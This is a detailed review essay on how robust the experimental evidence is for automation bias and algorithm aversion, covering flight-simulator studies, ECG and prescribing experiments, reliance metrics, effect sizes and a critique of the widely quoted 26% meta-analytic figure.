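# How robust is the experimental evidence on automation bias and algorithm aversion?

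## What the two effects are and how experiments measure them

Automation bias is the tendency to make more errors because one relies on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose an algorithm's judgment less often than a human's, or to give it less weight, even when the algorithm is at least as good. In early studies, psychologists documented automation bias in flight simulators and algorithm aversion in experiments where people watched a forecasting model make mistakes. Researchers have since looked for both effects in hospitals, courts and public offices, and the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

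That law is the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias in the Act, and they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that pushed the dates back, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August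 2028 for AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias still occurs with new AI tools, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and users' accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they held a favourable view of AI.

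### Two opposite errors

Mosier and colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", a definition that appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring. They divided the resulting errors into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a doctor cancels a safe prescription because the software raises a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously and nobody looks further because no alert appears.

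Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, in which people accept wrong advice or miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Algorithm aversion refers to under-reliance, in which people reject correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse in 1997, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) still treats them as opposites. Some researchers use "algorithm aversion" only for what happens after people have seen the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when the experimenter attributes it to an algorithm rather than to a person. It is the reverse of aversion, but it differs from automation bias because the extra weight may go to correct advice.

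Over-reliance and under-reliance on the same aid can both occur, in different people or on different tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams answering quiz questions with AI help, a strong team under-relied and a weak one over-relied, and a team's skill at the questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not by themselves show that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. The two effects can also be hard to tell apart. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, because teams that trusted the AI that agreed with them were counted as failing to take advice.

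Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may cause the opposite error, leading overseers to discount AI output too heavily, and that Article 14 may even give providers an incentive to encourage this. Whether such measures do more good than harm depends on how large each effect is, and estimates of their size depend a good deal on how experimenters measure them.

### Three experimental designs

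In the classic test of automation bias, researchers give some people an aid that is sometimes wrong and compare them with people who have no aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that warned of errors, and a control condition had no warnings. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in the control condition, which is the omission effect. They also acted on false alerts. People make mistakes without an aid too, so researchers need the control condition to know how many of the errors the aid caused.

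This design cannot show whether the aid is worth having, because the experimenter decides how often it fails. If the two percentages apply to the same base rate of error, the prescribing software would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about four cases in ten. Laboratory aids often fail far more frequently than anyone would tolerate in a working system, because the experimenter needs enough failures to analyze.

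Experiments on algorithm aversion often use a one-time choice instead. Participants choose whether an algorithm or a human will make a forecast, with their payment depending on its accuracy, and researchers measure the share who choose the algorithm. The choice is easy to understand and has real stakes, but because it is all or nothing, it can't show whether someone would have liked to use the algorithm a little. If the human is the participant, a preference for their own forecast may reflect overconfidence, and they might have rejected a human expert's forecast just as readily. Preferring the human is also an error only if the participant had reason to know the algorithm was better.

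The judge–adviser experiment gets at degrees of reliance. A participant (the judge) makes a numerical estimate, sees advice, and may then revise the estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 430 km. The weight of advice is (430 − 400) ÷ (500 − 400) = 0.3, so the person has moved 30% of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

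People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from others, according to earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is the common benchmark for rational use, because averaging two independent estimates cancels out some of the error in each, but it is right only when the two sources are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. If an algorithm's typical error is half the person's, its error variance is a quarter of theirs, so the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. Someone who gave this algorithm a weight of 0.5 would look moderate but do worse on average than someone who copied it outright.

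So a low weight of advice does not by itself show algorithm aversion. To test for aversion, researchers give randomly assigned groups the same advice and vary only whether it is labeled "from an algorithm" or "from a person". If the weight is 0.3 under both labels, participants discount advice in general and show no particular aversion to algorithms.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe technical problems with the measure. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when people overshoot the advice or move away from it, and it becomes unstable when the first estimate and the advice are close. For example, a judge who starts at 499, sees advice of 500 and ends at 497 scores −2. Many researchers replace values outside the range with 0 or 1, which can distort the average. An average also hides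 how individuals behave. A mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or from one in which 30% of people adopt the advice fully and the rest ignore it.

### Why following wrong advice is not in itself a bias

If a person who is right 70% of the time alone always follows an aid that is right 90% of the time, every mistake they make is a commission error. An experimenter who counted only those errors would find only automation bias, even though the person's error rate had dropped from 30% to 10%.

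Suppose the person and the aid each answer 1,000 questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 630 questions and both are wrong on 30. Only the aid is right on 270, and only the person is right on 70. Suppose also that a second instrument, in plain view, contradicts the aid in 50 of those 70 cases and never does so when the aid is right. The table compares five ways of using the aid.

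| What the person does | Right answers out of 1,000 | Right first answers given up for wrong advice | Right advice rejected when it would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the aid | 700 | 0 | no advice seen |
| Always follows the aid | 900 | 70 | 0 |
| Follows it in half of all disagreements, at random | 800 | 35 | 135 |
| Overrides it only where the instrument contradicts it | 950 | 20 | 0 |
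| Overrides it in 50 disagreements, at random | about 870 | about 60 | about 40 |

Following the aid half the time instead of always halves the apparent bias but lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. The person who checks the instrument does best. Compared with that person, the one who always follows the aid shows automation bias in the full sense of the definition, because they could have avoided 50 of their commission errors with information they already had. The other 20 are unavoidable with an imperfect aid.

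Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw the same distinction in general terms. Much of the literature grades reliance by its outcome, so accepting advice is appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld object that nobody can know this when deciding. If two identical loan applications come with identical advice, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the same decision is graded right once and wrong once. In their more extreme example, a person is 60% accurate and an AI is 99.999% accurate, yet if the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer on the rare occasion when it is wrong, that still counts as over-reliance. They propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when people can expect the AI to do better than they would, given what they know. To apply this standard, an experimenter has to decide what participants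 knew or could easily have found out, and whether their reliance counts as appropriate depends on that decision.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea into a calculation. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

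They then calculate γ*, the value of γ for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. A person over-relies if their γ is above γ* and under-relies if it is below. In the table, the ideal decision-maker follows the aid in 290 of the 340 disagreements, so γ* is about 85%, while a person who always follows the aid has a γ of 100%.

People also need to override the aid in the right places. The person in the last row overrides it 50 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but in the wrong places, and ends up below the person who never overrides it. Guo and colleagues therefore split the lost accuracy into reliance loss, from following too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from failing to tell good advice from bad. When they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, they found that participants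 relied on the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their accuracy very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human's opinion, so an experiment like this can hardly reveal good human judgment.

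Average accuracy counts every error alike, but an overseer's job may be to stop the rare error that does great harm. On the figures above, and leaving the instrument aside, rejecting the aid in every disagreement becomes the better policy once wrongly accepting its answer does about four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it (270 ÷ 70). Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the legislators' focus on automation bias might reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so long as the power to decide does not shift to the machine. These are good reasons to want more checking, but they depend on how serious each kind of error is, and an experimenter who wants to call a behaviour biased has to state that in advance.

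Two comparisons would together show automation bias. First, people with a wrong aid must make more errors than people without one, on the same cases and with the same other information. Second, some other way of using the aid must do better across all cases, including those where the aid is right, and it must be possible with the information people have and worth the effort. Many experiments make the first comparison, but far fewer make the second. For a single real decision, neither may be available. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the bias to be hard to prove in court, partly because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the lack of a clear standard for when overseers recognise automation bias among the Act's open problems.

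### How recent studies score reliance

Experiments now usually ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes: people can keep a right answer despite wrong advice, abandon a right answer for wrong advice, switch from a wrong answer to right advice, or keep a wrong answer despite right advice. The scheme leaves out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

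Rosbach and colleagues used one of the four, the abandoned right answer, to measure automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. The rate of abandoned right answers was about 7%, and overall performance improved with the AI. By coincidence, the person in the table who always follows the aid also has a rate of 7%, and gains 20 percentage points by following it. A hospital can use this rate to see how often advice does damage, but not to judge whether the experts used the advice badly.

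Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found three competing methods. In ten experiments, researchers checked only whether the final answer followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. In another ten they compared first and final answers, and in two they assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. These methods can classify the same behaviour differently. For example, a person who starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and stays wrong is over-relying under the first method but is not counted under the second.

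Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and eight reported under-reliance. An experiment that counts only the AI errors people accept will make any increase in suspicion look like an improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore says test designers should measure how well people catch AI errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Results from such samples may not apply to a radiologist or a benefits officer with years of practice and a career at stake.

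### Reading the size and reliability of an effect

Experimenters report effect sizes in several units. A standardised mean difference (d, or g with a correction for small samples) is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people give an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and a person's advice 0.35, and the standard deviation is 0.30, then d is 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The groups still overlap heavily at 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, about 37% of the people in the higher group fall below the lower group's average.

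A risk ratio is the error rate in one group divided by the error rate in another. If 20% of assisted people and 15% of unassisted people get a case wrong, the ratio is 1.33, or "33% more errors". The ratio does not show the starting error rate. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the risk but adds only one error per hundred cases.

A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average. Heterogeneity is how much the true effect varies between studies, apart from sampling error, and it tends to be large in research on advice. The confidence interval shows only how precisely we know the average, so it can be narrow even when true effects vary widely. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall. Suppose the average d is 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.40, and true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.40. The prediction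 interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.1, so the next study could well find an effect in the opposite direction.

Publication bias distorts the evidence when significant results are published more often than null results. The distortion is greatest for small studies, because only large differences reach significance in them. With 20 people per group, a difference has to be about 0.64 standard deviations (d = 0.64) to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and journals publish only significant findings, every published study of this size that gets the direction right will overstate the effect at least threefold. Statisticians can look for signs of publication bias, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, but they cannot recover the missing studies.

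Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. This makes it harder to try out several analyses and report only the one that worked, but it doesn't fix a bad design, such as one without a control group.

Researchers can replicate a study directly, by repeating it with the same materials to find out whether the original result was a fluke, or conceptually, by testing the same claim with different materials to find out how far it extends. A failed conceptual replication is hard to interpret, because the claim may be false or the new task may differ in some way that matters. A successful direct replication doesn't show whether the effect exists outside the original task.

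## The flight-simulator experiments behind automation bias

Most of the founding experiments on automation bias came from a research programme that NASA supported in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran it. Computers had taken over much of the work of calculating routes and detecting faults in airliners, and the researchers wanted to know whether people stopped checking for themselves when a computer did it.

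### Professional pilots

The best-known result is slightly older and comes from a 1992 study in which Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots in a simulator an engine fire to deal with. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the study seminal and quote both percentages, but they don't give the number of pilots, which determines how easily chance could explain the gap. With four pilots in each group, the result would be three against one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With twelve in each group, it would be nine against three, which chance would produce about one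 time in 25. The figures also describe a single emergency, and pilots might have behaved differently in another.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, expecting that people who had to answer for their decisions would check more.

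The manipulation made no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues they expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be careful with operators' reports of their own checking. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors.

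The 1998 experiment had no group that flew without automation, so it shows that trained professionals make these errors but not how many of those errors the automation caused.

### Eighty students and twelve failures

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added the missing comparison, but with students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

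Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding, while the other half had only the map and gauges. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

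On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six events on which the aid stayed silent. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, so the omission rates were 41% and 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.)

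Yet the aided group did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Its middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 11.83 (99%) | 5.64 (47%) |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped being worthwhile once it failed on roughly 20% of events. However, Skitka and colleagues report in the journal article's summary that participants without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all events combined. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*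 (2000) presented the finding to the industry as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

The result is unlikely to be a fluke or a product of publication bias. The difference in omissions is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 40 people in each group a difference of about 0.45 would have been significant. The experiment also comes close to meeting both conditions for calling the behaviour a bias. Unaided people did better on the same events, and the aided students could have avoided their errors by checking instruments they knew to be accurate. Checking would have taken some attention, but they don't seem to have made much use of the attention they saved, because they followed the target no better than the unaided group.

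The experiment is weaker evidence for the size of the effect. The aid failed to report six events per person, which is a small sample of the ways an aid can fail, and anyone who was watching could easily notice them. When people already miss many events without an aid, an aid's failure to report them can do less harm. The wrong instructions usually called for action when the gauges called for no action or a different one, so some commission errors may reflect a preference for doing something. The participants were students earning course credit, and their aid failed about once every five or six minutes, whereas a working pilot may see a failure once in several years. Longer experience of a reliable system could make pilots less watchful than these students, while training and the fear of an accident could make them more watchful. The experiment doesn't show which influence is stronger.

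### Crews, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka tested whether a second crew member would catch what the first missed. She had 144 students use the aid on the same simulation, 48 alone and 96 in two-person crews. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events for which the aid gave no alert (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). A second crew member made no significant difference to either rate. But with 48 solo students and 48 crews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

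The same experiment tested three kinds of instruction. Students who heard the usual instruction, that they *could* verify the aid's directives, followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and students who heard that they *must* verify them followed 3.31. A third group, which also learned about the two kinds of error and people's tendency to over-rely on such aids, followed 2.59. The explanation thus reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction, while adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, even though the explanation covered them. The on-screen reminder could not help with omissions because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive.

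Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to accountability in 2000, again with students. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The manipulation had failed with professional pilots, who may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them, so its effect in a real cockpit is unclear.

In these follow-ups, the errors recurred at rates in the same range as before. The follow-ups are weaker evidence that the aid causes the errors, because everyone in the crew experiment had the aid. The same small team also did nearly all of this work, and its student experiments used the same software. Experiments with control groups on other tasks, such as the prescribing study described earlier, therefore test the basic effect more independently than any of the cockpit follow-ups.

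### Failing to look, or trusting too much

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the instrument that contradicts it, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Making the contradicting evidence more visible should help with the first but not the second.

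Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. In one, which she modelled on the 1992 engine emergency, 70 students read that the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. Another 69 students read a scenario about a car, and their average was −0.01.

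She concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from a failure to check. The evidence points that way, but the scenarios made the choice very easy because students only had to pick the larger of two percentages. A pilot has to find the contradicting reading, interpret it and judge how far to trust it, usually while doing something else. The average also hid some individual differences. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

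In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined this work with research on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People have limited attention, and when an aid seems dependable they turn it to their other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both problems to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues.

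Their evidence on complacency came largely from laboratory experiments in which people doing several tasks at once missed failures of an automated monitor that they caught easily when monitoring was their only job. For automation bias they relied heavily on the experiments by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, so the review organises those findings more than it confirms them. Their conclusion that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias is too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", because the explanation reduced commission errors in the crew experiment.

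The student data fit the attention part of the account better than the overtrust part. Students who used the aid estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its reliability. But those who said the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.59). The correlations with saying the aid let them offload responsibility were similar or higher. Because the study had 39 people and gave the questionnaire at the end, it is difficult to know whether these attitudes caused the errors or whether students who had relied on the aid then described it that way.

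Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting a computer-read electrocardiogram. People with plenty of time to check may still not make the effort, or may look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

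If people stop watching what a machine does well, a more capable machine should leave them less prepared for its failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher in a system that recommends an action than in one that only analyses information, and higher still in one that also carries out the action.

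Several of them published their main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in 2014. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance. They gave conditions a tied rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then correlated the two rankings and averaged the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

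| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these averages went in the predicted direction, though the one for workload just missed significance. The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that recommend or take action. The correlation there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure appears to come from only two experiments, both from Manzey's own group.

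These numbers show the direction of an effect but not its size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference, large or small, produces a correlation of 1 or −1. A real difference in a small experiment may not reach significance and so count as zero. "Breakdown" in this analysis means that the automation stops and the operator has to take over by hand. That is a different problem from following wrong advice, and the analysts counted omission and commission errors under situation awareness. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

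Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation neither reduced their workload nor worsened their performance when something failed. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

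Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had presented these results two years earlier in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, together with an older experiment on automated procedures. They report that automation in the older experiment made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The published statistics imply that this experiment had only six to thirteen participants, depending on the design. The presentation describes them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. Its table of six experiments in realistic settings, including the two nuclear ones, shows no case in which more automation worsened awareness or the response to a failure. However, several of those experiments never measured the response to a failure, and a null result in a small sample is weak evidence that there is no effect.

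Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 study. The failure was a valve that would not close, while the automation under test, a computerised procedure system, kept working. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important rather than what the readings currently were. Finally, operators' ratings of their own difficulties in staying "in the loop" did fit the lumberjack effect. In their own presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning mark that result as support for the model (p < 0.01).

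In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and stood by their conclusion. They also said that the critics had misrepresented them on one point. They had already defended the awareness test in their 2018 presentation, saying that it had picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Better data from students would not answer their more general objection, which they made in an earlier exchange. They argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so results from simple tasks may not carry over at all.

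Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis contained few experiments with real operators, and they call the question of complex workplaces open, which seems right. Their objection about the valve is the most important one for automation bias. A crew whose procedure system is working properly has no wrong advice to follow, so the nuclear experiment gives no reason to think that licensed operators would resist wrong advice. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that more automation always leaves experts less aware of what is going on. Settling the dispute would require testing enough licensed crews with a support system that itself makes mistakes, and measuring their performance both when it is right and when it is wrong.

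## The 26 per cent figure: wrong advice in medicine

The nuclear crews never received wrong advice, but medical researchers have given it to working professionals in studies since at least the 1990s. Their most quoted result comes from *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), which covers 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. In the review, wrong advice from clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians with diagnosis or treatment, raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

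Only four of the 74 studies contributed to the 26 per cent figure. Goddard gives the full calculation in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), and calls it a "small, indicative meta-analysis".

### Four studies out of 74

Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that had high quality scores and similar methods. Three of them tested doctors on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity on which software often prints its own diagnosis. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family physicians and general internists ten written cases, each with an ECG, and half of the doctors also saw the computer's report. Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without a computer's interpretation. Southern (2009), in *The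 effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) a single ECG, and some of their handouts included a computer report that wrongly diagnosed acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle. In the fourth study, Sowan (2006) compared how well nurses detected errors in drug infusions when they used computer-generated orders and when they used handwritten ones.

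| Study | Wrong decisions with the computer | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Southern 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| Sowan 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
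| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

All four ratios are above 1, but two of the intervals include 1, so those two studies are not significant on their own. Hillson's and Tsai's experiments, with 70 doctors in total, carry 77% of the weight. The estimated heterogeneity (I², the share of variation between results beyond chance) is 0%, but an estimate from four small studies can easily miss real differences. The standard formula for a prediction interval gives about 0.95 to 1.67, so a similar fifth study could find no effect without contradicting the other four.

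Goddard had too few studies to test for publication bias. The way she chose them may also have pushed the average up. She introduces them as the four healthcare papers that "found that participant accuracy decreased" with wrong advice. If papers had to report that finding to be included, the average was bound to come out above 1. Elsewhere in the review she mentions studies that found no automation bias even though it could have emerged. One of them, by Moberg (2001), tested computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious spots on medical images. People found the software's false alarms fairly easy to dismiss because they were generally different from the ones people raise themselves.

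Two of the four studies fit the question badly. In Southern's, the false report made no significant difference to how residents read the ECG (P = 0.62), but it did affect treatment. Of the residents given the false report, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow, against 10% of those without it. Even among residents who had read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the false report raised the share recommending revascularisation from 25% to 54%, perhaps because it made them more confident in their own mistake. Goddard's pool has 210 observations from these 105 residents. The totals are consistent with her counting each resident twice, once for the reading and once for the treatment. In that case, the 1.57 in the table combines a ratio of about 1.2 for the reading with one of about 3.0 for the treatment.

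Sowan's study may not have involved wrong advice. *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010) appears to describe the same experiment. The errors were in the infusion pump settings, and the nurses had to catch them by checking the pumps against the orders. A nurse who missed an error had therefore overlooked a discrepancy rather than followed a computer's bad recommendation.

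These problems hardly change the average. Without Sowan's study, the same calculation again gives 1.26. If we also count only the reading or only the treatment in Southern's study, it gives 1.22 or 1.25. But the confidence interval is probably too narrow, because Goddard's calculation treats 834 decisions as independent. Many came from the same people (40 doctors made Hillson's 120), and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Experiments published between 1995 and 2009 still provide reasonable evidence that a wrong computer report misleads some doctors reading ECGs, but little evidence about other tasks.

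### What 26% means in practice

In the pooled studies, clinicians got 42% of these decisions wrong without the computer and 54% wrong with it. The difference is 12 percentage points, or roughly one extra wrong decision for every eight pieces of wrong advice.

The baseline error rate of 42% is very high, probably because the researchers used difficult cases. Suppose doctors working alone make mistakes in 10% of cases. A risk ratio of 1.26 raises this to 12.6%, or 2.6 extra errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. If the software is wrong in one case out of 20, it causes 0.13 extra errors per 100 cases, or about one in 770. Correct advice in the other 95 cases would have to prevent only 0.13 errors to offset these.

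But the ratio probably changes with the baseline error rate. It can't hold for very hard tasks, because at a baseline of 85% it would imply that doctors are wrong 107% of the time. On easy tasks it can be far higher. When the aid in the flight simulator stayed silent, the ratio was about 14, because students rarely missed those events without the aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the ratio for wrong decision support was nearly 1.9. Predicting the harm from a particular system requires data on a similar task, for which the 26% figure is a poor substitute.

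People who quote the 26% figure don't always make its source clear. A June 2026 post on the blog *Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care* presents it together with the 74 studies, so a reader could easily take it for an average of all of them. Rosbach and colleagues, in their pathology study, credit the figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. They describe a meta-analysis of ECG interpretation and drug administration, which matches Goddard's four studies, as does the number. A reader who sees both attributions might think two separate analyses had found 26%.

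### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Goddard considered the clearest sign of automation bias to be the negative consultation, in which a clinician abandons a right answer after seeing wrong advice. This measure excludes clinicians who were already wrong. In the pooled studies, which counted all wrong decisions, clinicians made 54 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but they would have made about 42 of them anyway.

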